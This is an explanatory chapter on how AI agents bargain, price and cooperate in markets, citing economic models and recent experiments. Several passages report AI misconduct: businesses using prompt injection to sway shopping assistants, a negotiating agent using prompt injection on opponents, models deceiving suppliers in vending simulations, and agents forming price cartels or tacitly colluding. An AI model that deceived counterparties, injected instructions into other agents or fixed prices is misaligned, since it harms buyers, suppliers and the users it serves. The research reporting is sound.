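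Training may help sellers' agents bargain better. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent faces three buyers whose opening bids are between 9.00 and 10.50 dollars. An untrained agent approached only the buyer who had bid 10.50, though one of the others could have paid far more. After training on the results of such sales, the agent first quoted its list price of 34.99 dollars to all three and watched how they reacted. It sold for 32.50 dollars and captured 85 percent of the possible gain, compared with 1.5 percent for the untrained agent. These figures come from individual transcripts, but they suggest that settling on the first attractive signal isn't a fixed limit of language models.

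### False claims in the shop window

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards, invented crowds of happy customers or spread fear about competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding text in the description that was written to look like an instruction to the assistant. The table shows how much these tactics increased payments to the dishonest business.

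| Assistant's model | False awards, popularity and fear | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect, with the stronger version in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Clear increase | Often captured all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | Large increase | Often captured all payments |

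Sonnet 4.5 resisted every lie but was among the models that most often took the first offer, so resistance to one kind of manipulation doesn't carry over to the other. Where an assistant believes false awards, a restaurant can gain more by claiming one, which costs nothing, than by improving its kitchen. The restaurant doesn't need to know which model it is dealing with, because a lie that works on only a tenth of assistants is still profitable if the rest ignore it. Honest sellers lose those customers, which gives them a reason to lie too.

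The market's operator may not want to stop this. A platform that earns a commission on every sale, for instance, might prefer assistants that buy quickly. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers each learn, without any agreement, to exploit shopping agents' biases in ways that reinforce each other.

### Training an agent to win customers

In that experiment, the businesses' lies were part of the design. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, asked whether an agent starts to deceive when its developer trains it only to win. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three settings: selling products, campaigning for election and posting about the news.

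In El and Zou's sales experiment, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 real electronics products. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personas, said which pitch they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch the majority preferred and the reasoning that produced it. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. Neither version rewarded lying, and El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

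With the second version, simulated customers preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's in 56 percent of comparisons on new products, and human judges also preferred them 56 percent of the time. But the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. One model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which wasn't in the product information.

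El and Zou correctly report this as a 14 percent increase in misrepresentation, but it amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. Qwen's rate rose from 0.91 to 1.27 percent, although its sales hardly improved. The largest change was in Qwen's news posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. In Llama's news posts, it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. With a second simulated audience, described by demographic data such as age and income instead of life stories, misrepresentation in sales still rose on average, but disinformation in the election setting didn't.

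The experiment therefore shows only a tendency towards dishonesty. It is still worrying for markets because the pressure was mild. The training made one pass through the data, and nobody checked the claims. A company that retrained its sales agent every week on whatever sold best would apply the same pressure many times over. If the customers are agents too, the training will favour whatever persuades those agents, as El and Zou point out. In the simulated arithmetic market described earlier, selection by profit similarly produced agents that unintentionally gave cheap wrong answers.

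Newer models also deceive without any such training when they run a business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models operate a simulated vending machine for a year to make as much money as they can. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. The buyer was the deceiver in these cases, so a seller's agent needs protection from false claims as much as a customer's does.

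### Skills as lemons

A buyer of a skill often can't tell whether it is good or safe, even after using it for weeks. Economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* analysed this problem using the example of second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad (the lemons) and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. Average quality then falls, buyers offer even less, and the market may disappear, even though buyers would have paid enough for a car they knew was good.

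Suppose a good translation skill is worth 10 dollars to a buyer, and each copy sold costs its maker 6 dollars in updates, support and lost business. A bad skill is worth nothing and costs its maker nothing. If buyers can't tell good skills from bad ones, they will pay at most 10g dollars, where g is the fraction of skills on offer that are good. Makers of good skills need at least 6 dollars per copy, so they stay only if g is at least 0.6. If only half the skills are good, buyers will pay at most 5 dollars, so the makers of good skills stop selling, and the 4-dollar gain from each of those sales is lost.

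A skill can also do harm. Suppose a good skill is worth 10 dollars to the buyer, and a bad one steals data and costs the buyer 20 dollars on average. If g is the share of good skills, a random skill is worth 10g − 20(1 − g) dollars, which reaches 6 dollars only if g is at least 0.87. When half the skills are bad, a random skill is worth −5 dollars, so a sensible buyer would refuse it even if it were free.

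In Akerlof's market, low prices hurt sellers of both good and bad cars. But the maker of a malicious skill profits from access to the buyer's accounts and may be happy to give the skill away. A low price therefore drives out honest makers who charge for their work, while malicious makers stay. Honest makers who publish free skills for other reasons also stay, so a free registry can survive where a market in Akerlof's model would collapse.

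Buyers on OpenClaw's registry have a hard time telling harmful skills from safe ones. Signs of privileged actions are nearly useless as a warning because so many skills have them, and a buyer who avoided all of those skills would have little left to choose from. A backup skill, for example, needs to read files just as a skill that steals them does.

Asking other agents which skills they trust doesn't solve the problem either, because many of those agents may be false identities, as on Moltbook and in the public agent registers. Anyone who can create a hundred accounts can give a malicious skill a hundred recommendations. Buyers then face the lemons problem with recommendations as well as with skills.

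The registry can restore the market by screening skills. In the example where half the skills are malicious, a scanner that never rejects a good skill has to catch about 85 percent of the bad ones before buyers will pay 6 dollars. A seller's record of past sales could also help, but it offers little protection at the beginning and end of the seller's career. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) asks sellers' agents in a simulated market whether they would sell low quality while buyers can't yet see their history, and again in a last round after which their reputation will be deleted.

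### Three prices for one translation

Even when buyers can judge quality, sellers have to decide what to charge. Suppose Ines's agent and a rival both sell legal translations, which cost 2 dollars each in computing. If the two agents offer a total of Q translations a day, each translation sells for 17 − Q dollars. Fractional quantities below are averages over several days.

If the translations are identical, each agent can take all the customers by charging slightly less than the other. They undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of 2 dollars, and neither makes a profit. Economists call competition in prices Bertrand competition.

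In Cournot competition, each seller decides how much to offer and the market sets the price. If Ines's agent offers x translations and the rival offers y, Ines earns x(15 − x − y), which is highest at x = (15 − y)/2. The same holds for the rival, so in equilibrium each offers 5. If the two acted as a monopoly, they would maximise their total profit, Q(15 − Q), by offering Q = 7.5 translations in total, or 3.75 each.

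| | Translations per day | Price | Profit per seller | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price competition | 15 | $2.00 | $0 | $112.50 | $112.50 |
| Cournot competition | 10 | $7.00 | $25.00 | $50.00 | $100.00 |
| Joint monopoly | 7.5 | $9.50 | $28.13 | $28.13 | $84.38 |

Buyers' gain is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. When the sellers move from Cournot competition to joint monopoly, together they gain 6.25 dollars a day and the buyers lose 21.88. Cooperation among sellers can therefore hurt everyone else more than it helps the sellers. The buyers aren't players in the game, so a study that counts only the agents in it would leave out their loss.

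For the sellers, the joint monopoly is a social dilemma like the exchange of skills. If the rival offers 3.75, Ines's agent does best by offering 5.625, which raises its profit from 28.13 to 31.64 dollars and lowers the rival's to 21.09. With the grim trigger described earlier, the sellers can keep the high price if the probability of another day of trading is at least 9/17, or 0.53. The probability must be at least 0.61 with four sellers and 0.75 with ten.

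In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two copies of Gemini Pro play a game with these payoffs. Both started by offering 5. In round 2, one cut its offer to 4 and earned 24 instead of 25, while the other earned 30. The second agent then cut its offer too, and by round 5 both were offering 3.75. When the experimenters made one agent offer 5.625, the other retaliated by offering 5. It returned to 3.75 after the first agent offered only 2.5 to make up for the betrayal. Cooperation broke down as the game neared its announced end, and in the last round one agent played the selfish best reply.

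The agents had never discussed prices, but their prompt may have encouraged them to cooperate. The one cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues print, for a related game about sharing network capacity, includes instructions to signal willingness to cooperate and to punish exploitation. Agents told simply to maximise long-run earnings made slow, cautious changes that depended on the starting point, and those told to consider only the current round reached the Cournot outcome. The experiment shows that a model can carry out a collusive strategy, but is much weaker evidence that it would choose one. Yao and colleagues call 3.75 each the social optimum because their calculation includes only the two agents.

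### Pricing programs that learn to charge more

Concern about such pricing is older than language models. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that two simple programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in the long run. Their products were similar but not identical, so a seller that charged slightly more still kept some customers. After long training, if one program cut its price, the other did too for a while, and then both returned to the high price. Critics doubted that businesses would use programs that take so long to train and are easy for competitors to exploit.

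Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents saw all past prices but couldn't send messages. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. When the prompt repeated the importance of profit, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. When it instead mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

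Some of the agents' written plans mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose again. It set substantially higher prices. The concern about retaliation therefore influenced the agents' choices and wasn't just added afterwards to explain them. The main result also held for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning.

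Real sellers will use different models, and the result depends on which ones. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers for 200 rounds, using cheap versions of four models with little or no reasoning. The product's cost was 1, the competitive price 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price 2.05. The middle column below gives the sellers' profit on a scale from the competitive level (0 percent) to the monopoly level (100 percent).

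| Sellers in the market | Profit above the competitive level | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT agents charged more than a monopolist would have and lost so many sales that they earned less than competitive profits. In four of the twenty all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00, the price that every Gemini agent had named in the first round. They earned less than half the competitive profit but described this as stable cooperation. This looks like the attachment to a first number that also appears in negotiations, and here it hurt both buyers and sellers.

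Mixing models doesn't reliably prevent high prices, as the market of Gemini and Claude agents shows. But an agent that leads prices up mostly enriches its user's competitors. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, and Claude more than Gemini, because each priced slightly below the agent that led prices up.

The information an agent sees affects prices as much as the model it runs. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied two sellers of an identical product, where the cheaper one gets all the customers. Agents that set a single price each round and saw the full history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices well above cost. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and periodically chose a range of prices to try gradually lowered their prices towards cost. In a market with differentiated products,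 hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each lowered prices more than any other single change.

In the AI-Work labour market described earlier, though, publishing the winning bids made agents undercut each other and lowered prices. The number of sellers probably explains the difference. Two sellers can watch each other and respond directly to a price cut, whereas when ten agents bid for jobs, the losers mostly use the published price to judge how low to bid next time. A price transparency rule that helps buyers in a crowded market could therefore hurt them where only two sellers remain.

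### Cartels among vending machines

The agents in these markets could not communicate. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' test, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel there, raised the price of bottled water to $3 and congratulated itself on the coordination. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the next models in the series also formed cartels, though Opus 4.8 did so less than its predecessors.

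The models didn't reliably avoid price-fixing, even after identifying it as illegal. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, another of the company's posts, quotes Claude Fable 5 ruling out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, the model considered a pricing agreement that could pass as market stabilisation. Fable 5 started every cartel in the first five runs.

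The agreements often failed. In a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined several price agreements and broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. None of the three newer models colluded in the September 2026 test, in which all three deceived their suppliers. That test had only four arena games, too few to establish that newer models no longer form cartels.

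Agents also fix prices outside vending machine businesses. A post on the forum LessWrong, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes a simulated auction where sellers had an optional chat channel. The sellers were told to maximise profit and given no instructions about collusion. Models from every major developer used the channel to agree on minimum prices. Such messages leave evidence, but agents can also reach the same prices without communicating. Lee notes that a court may have little to act on in that case, because competition law generally requires an agreement.

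### Why the high price may not last

The truces broke, as one would expect from the Cournot example. Each cartel member earns more by selling a little extra at the high price, and the temptation grows as more sellers join. A cartel also has to notice cheating. Yao and colleagues found that groups of agents failed to cooperate when they could see only the total quantity offered, even though that was enough to work out the price. In a market for copyable skills, a high price would also attract newcomers, since anyone who has bought a skill can use it to become a seller.

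Some of the high prices in the experiments lasted only because no competitor challenged them. In Lee's markets, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three charge the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. After the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five. They kept prices high out of habit and posed no credible threat of retaliation, so a more aggressive competitor could have taken much of their business. Bichler and colleagues' experiments included such a competitor, a conventional learning program that priced just below the language model. It earned 71 percent of the two sellers' total profit over 300 rounds, and the language model stopped charging its high price after about 200 rounds.

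Evidence from real markets is less reassuring. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Petrol stations have few neighbours, display their prices to everyone and face little threat of new entrants. Collusion between agents should be harder to break in such markets than among many sellers of something that is cheap to copy, though in either case customers overpay for as long as it lasts.

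How quickly a cartel breaks down also depends on the buyers' agents. Suppose two sellers charge the same high price and share 100 customers equally. If every customer's agent compares prices, a seller that cuts its price by a cent goes from 50 customers to 100. If only one agent in ten compares prices and the rest take whichever offer comes first, the same cut wins just five more customers. The bias towards the first offer therefore helps fast sellers, and it also helps cartels keep prices high because a seller gains so little by undercutting them.

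## What happens when one side has the stronger agent

The buyer's agent and the seller's agent often have to bargain over second-hand goods, rents, wages and supply contracts, because there is no posted price that a competitor could undercut. One agent may be better at bargaining than the other.

### Dividing the gain from a sale

Suppose Ines is selling a desk and Tom wants it. Ines won't accept less than 40 dollars, and Tom won't pay more than 100. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both better off than no sale. The surplus is the size of this range, 60 dollars, and the price determines only how Ines and Tom divide it. If Tom's limit were 30 dollars, no price would suit both, and their agents should stop negotiating.

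Reservation prices depend on outside options, which are what each party can do if the talks fail. If a nearby shop sells the same desk for 80 dollars, Tom's limit falls to 80, however much he likes the desk.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing a surplus. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains:

**(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)**

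Here u is a party's payoff from the deal and d is its payoff without one. For the desk, the product is (p − 40)(100 − p), which is highest at a price p of 70 dollars, halfway between the limits. With the shop nearby, the product is (p − 40)(80 − p), and the price falls to 60 dollars. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The rule leaves no Pareto improvement, treats parties in identical positions alike, doesn't depend on the units of payoff, and gives the same answer if outcomes it wouldn't have picked are removed.

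The formula assumes that both sides bargain equally well. A common extension raises the seller's gain to the power α (alpha) and the buyer's to the power 1 − α, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures the seller's bargaining strength. The price of the desk is then 40 + 60α.

| Strength of Ines's agent (α) | Price | Ines gains | Tom gains | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $58 | $18 | $42 | $60 |
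| 0.5 | $70 | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| 0.7 | $82 | $42 | $18 | $60 |

If Ines gets a better agent, Tom loses as much on the price as she gains. Suppose an upgrade costs 5 dollars and moves the price 12 dollars in the upgrader's favor. Each of them gains by upgrading, whether or not the other does, but if both upgrade, the price stays at 70 dollars and each is 5 dollars poorer. Buying bargaining skill can therefore be a social dilemma, even though the bargaining is zero-sum.

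### When hard bargaining loses the deal

The table assumes that the agents always agree. In practice they don't know each other's limits. Suppose Ines's agent knows only that Tom's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 100 dollars, and it names one final price, p. Its expected gain is (p − 40)(100 − p)/60, which is highest when p is 70 dollars. Half the time Tom's limit is below 70 dollars and the desk goes unsold, although he values it more than Ines does. Expected welfare is 22.50 dollars, compared with 30 if every worthwhile sale went through.

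If the agent could work out Tom's limit, it would charge slightly less than that and never lose a sale. Ines would get nearly the whole surplus, and welfare would return to 30. A more skilled agent can therefore lower or raise welfare, depending on whether its skill lies in holding firm or in working out the other side's limit.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which five models from 2025 bargained over second-hand and Amazon products in 15,000 negotiations. OpenAI's o3, the strongest bargainer, took 77 percent of the surplus in its deals as a seller and still closed 96 percent of the sales that could benefit both sides. It opened at three times its cost and then made large concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it got only 24 percent of the surplus and closed the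 fewest deals.

In Bergemann and colleagues' scenarios where the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, no deal should have happened, but GPT-4.1 sellers still sold at a loss to o3 buyers 11.5 percent of the time. Each of those sales lowered welfare because the product went to someone who valued it less.

### Project Deal

The best evidence about real goods comes from Project Deal, a market Anthropic set up for employees of its San Francisco office in December 2025. Sixty-nine people volunteered, and each got a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging platform without human involvement.

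Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants completed a survey before learning about the two models and which market was real. The real one was an all-Opus market, where the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the goods in person.

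In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Across all four markets, the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. These differences are about 13 and 12 percent of the average price, $20.05. One person's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus was.

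The two extra deals per person don't show that better agents made the market as a whole more productive. The real market had slightly fewer deals than the average of the other three (199). Opus agents may have reached good partners before Haiku agents did.

Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, for example by starting with a very low offer. These instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on the prices people got or paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Anthropic notes that the lack of an effect is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompt their agents affects how well the agents perform.

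People with the weaker agent hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. They could compare the outcomes side by side, which customers in an ordinary market can't do. But 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, and some may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

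The setting was also unusually friendly. Volunteers from one AI company traded with colleagues, using money from their employer, and no professional seller was trying to exploit them. Both models came from the same developer. Participants were randomly assigned a model, but the deals were not random, so the estimated price effects may be too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities.

### Cars, houses and an iPhone over budget

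*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulates negotiations with higher stakes and models from more developers. Nine models bargained over real electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller's agent received the wholesale cost. To measure the effect of unequal agents, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared pairings on 39 negotiations that all of them had completed.

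| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail | Average payment, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

The 14 percent is a fall in the price paid, although the paper presents it as lost profit. Profit falls by a larger percentage. For example, a dealer who buys something for 80 dollars and sells it for 86 instead of 100 loses 70 percent of the profit. However, the average payment was about 1.4 million dollars, so the last column mostly reflects expensive property.

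Other losses came mostly from the agent's own mistakes, and a weaker opponent wouldn't reliably have prevented them. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in 12 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6 percent, while o3 and GPT-4.1 did so in 2 to 3 percent. One agent with a 500-dollar budget agreed to pay 900 dollars for an iPhone, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025). Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the retail price. Weak buyers' agents also kept haggling until the 30-round limit after the seller had named its lowest price.

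Some sellers did lose deals here by bargaining hard. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but closed so few sales that its total profit was low. GPT-3.5 closed many sales at thin margins, and GPT-4.1 earned 13 times GPT-3.5's total profit. Even o3 closed fewer deals than average, though it had closed more than average against Bergemann and colleagues' agents. Those agents' prompts included expert advice on how to open and when to concede, which may explain part of the difference. A model that closes many deals in one setting therefore may not do so in another.

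### How much instructions can do

Project Deal's finding on instructions doesn't hold everywhere. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) describes a competition in which the agents ran on the same model but followed different prompts, written by 278 participants. The agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer in 180,098 negotiations, including those in the preliminary round. A language model scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and firmness).

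Warm agents claimed more value on average, but only because they reached more agreements. When they did reach a deal, they earned less than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but more of their talks ended without one. These findings are correlations because the participants chose their own prompts, and people who write warm prompts may also write better ones.

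The best agent overall worked through its goals, limits and possible concessions before making offers, and it reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their positions. It ranked in the bottom 4 percent on opponents' ratings of their experience, which would matter if they could refuse to deal with it again.

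Jared Curhan, who led the competition, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating anyway. This fits Nash's formula, in which the party with the worse outside option gets worse terms even if both agents are equally skilled.

Several differences may explain why instructions mattered in the competition and not in Project Deal. The competitors refined their prompts over several days, whereas Anthropic's employees gave a short interview. "Bargain hard" may also be a poor instruction. The competition produced far more data, which made smaller effects detectable.

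### Newer models

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested newer models in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer that knew whether demand for a product was high or low had to agree on a quantity and a payment with a seller that didn't know. GPT-5.2 kept 65 percent of the surplus when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept only 48 percent when it sold to GPT-5.2. The total surplus was about the same as when each model negotiated with a copy of itself, so, as in the desk example, the stronger agent changed how the surplus was divided but had little effect on its size.

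Across developers, a model's strength was a poor guide to its share of the surplus. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's top model in the test, kept only 27 percent when selling to the top models from OpenAI and Google, while Gemini 3 Pro got 67 percent as a buyer. A user who pays for a developer's best model can't assume it will bargain well in every role.

The stronger models largely avoided the worst mistake, which was agreeing to a deal at a loss. At least one side did so in 19 percent of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6 percent between mid-range ones and none between the strongest. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the test without built-in reasoning, accounted for most of these deals. A simple program that checks the profit before an agent signs could prevent them even with a weak model.

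Liang and Xu's prompts also stated how much value each side lost with every further round of talks. These loss rates explained far more of the variation in how agents split the surplus than the strength of the model did. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini were paired, the buyer got about 67 percent of the surplus if the seller was the impatient one and 26 percent if the buyer was. Since a round takes an agent seconds, a user gives up almost nothing by telling an agent to be patient. But both agents in this test were told both loss rates, and an opponent might not believe a claim of patience that it can't check.

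Results from two other benchmarks are consistent with this. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated business for a year and bargain with suppliers. On the benchmark's bargaining measure, where accepting a supplier's first quote scores 0.50, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.60. Differences between models were about four times as large as differences between types of supplier. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), models that settled quickly captured less surplus, and 12 of the 13 models did better as sellers than as buyers.

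### Would unequal agents make people more unequal?

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of advantage: having an agent at all, having a better one, and being able to run more of them. They argue that agents differ from earlier tools because one person's agent can compete directly against another's. If better agents cost more, richer people will get better terms and can spend what they save on still better agents.

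Suppose a weak agent loses its user 2 percent on every negotiated purchase, and a strong one avoids that loss but costs 240 dollars more a year. A household that negotiates 20,000 dollars' worth of purchases a year saves 400 dollars with the strong agent, for a net gain of 160 dollars. A household that negotiates 8,000 dollars' worth would save only 160 dollars, so the upgrade isn't worth buying. Both households choose sensibly, and the richer one's advantage grows every year. If people can't tell that their agent is getting them poor terms, some who would benefit from an upgrade won't buy it either.

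The experiments support only the first step of this argument, that better agents get better terms. None of them followed users for years or let the winners spend their gains on better agents. Zhu and colleagues even found that agents with large budgets bargained less and got discounts up to 9 percentage points smaller than agents with small budgets did, so rich users might overpay.

One reply is that strong models are becoming cheap. A long negotiation in which the model reads 100,000 text tokens and writes 20,000 costs 36 cents at o3's list price in Bergemann and colleagues' study, much less than the $2.68 a better seller's agent earned on an average item in Project Deal. The $240 premium may therefore be far too high. Sharp and colleagues also expect that a cheaper tier may become good enough for most purposes. This would prevent overspending and loss-making deals, which come mostly from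 weak models. It wouldn't necessarily equalise how the surplus is divided, because that depends on how an agent compares with its opponent. GPT-5-mini, for example, rarely accepts a loss but still does worse than GPT-5.2.

Posted prices offer more protection, but only as long as sellers keep posting them and buyers can insist on them. When a supermarket charges everyone 3 dollars for coffee, an agent that reads the label correctly pays 3 dollars however well or badly it negotiates. But posted prices are common partly because haggling takes up staff time, which agents save. A seller's agent could then charge each customer the most that customer's agent will accept. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 took 68 percent of the surplus when it sold to a copy of itself and 88 percent when it sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

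Competition among sellers limits the damage by improving the buyer's outside option. If another seller offers Tom the same desk for 45 dollars, he and Ines have only 5 dollars to divide. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 then costs him 1 dollar instead of 12. But his agent has to find the other offer, and agents that accept the first proposal they receive lose this advantage. Sellers' agents can also fail to exploit competition among buyers. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning contacted nearly all of its three buyers but captured only 18 percent of the available surplus.

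The danger is therefore greatest where the surplus is large and alternatives are few, as when a nurse negotiates a salary with the only hospital in town. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials would do little for the nurse if the hospital has a better agent, because she has no other employer to turn to.

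That paper leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than the inequality people already face. A nurse without an agent already bargains alone against a hospital that has lawyers and salary data. In the bargaining games in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), groups of people and groups of language models earned similar totals, so replacing a person with an agent wouldn't necessarily get that person better terms. But many people never negotiate their salary, and even a mediocre agent could help them.

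## Rules that make cooperation pay: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

A more capable agent can get its user a better price, but it can't get its user out of a social dilemma, because defecting is still the agent's best choice. Users can escape the dilemma through a cooperation mechanism, an addition to the game that makes cooperation an equilibrium even for entirely self-interested agents.

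The exchange of skills shows how such mechanisms work. Adding 1 to every payoff in the earlier table produces a common version of the prisoner's dilemma without changing the incentives.

| | Tom's agent cooperates | Tom's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ines's agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 2.

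### A contract that fines the defector

Suppose both agents sign a contract under which an agent that defects while the other cooperates pays the other 2.

| | Tom's agent cooperates | Tom's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Ines's agent defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Ines's agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever Tom's agent does, so cooperation is the dominant action. Both agents cooperate, and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 would work, because an agent saves 1 by withholding its skill.

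The agents also have a reason to sign. The contract takes effect only if both do, so if Tom's agent signs, Ines's agent raises her payoff from 1 to 2 by signing too. If Tom's agent doesn't sign, her agent's signature changes nothing.

### A mediator that cooperates only for two

A mediator is a third party that can act on an agent's behalf. A public mediator announces its whole plan in advance. Suppose a public mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Each agent can still choose its own action instead of delegating.

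| | Tom's agent cooperates | Tom's agent defects | Tom's agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ines's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Ines's agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Ines's agent delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating gives Ines's agent the same payoff as defecting if Tom's agent cooperates or defects, and a higher one if Tom's agent also delegates. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than any other action and sometimes better. The guarantee is weaker than the contract's because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Tom's agent defects, Ines's agent gets 1 whether it defects or delegates.

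The mediator needs a different plan for a lone delegator, because if it cooperated in that case too, delegating would be the same as cooperating unconditionally, and Tom's agent could exploit the delegator. For skills, the mediator could be an escrow service that holds both files and releases them only once both have arrived. It would also have to test the files, or an agent could deposit a crippled version.

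### Direct and indirect reciprocity

If the same two agents keep meeting, each can cooperate because the other did so before. This is called direct reciprocity, and it needs no outside party. As shown earlier, it can work if the chance of another exchange is at least c/b, which is 1/2 with these payoffs.

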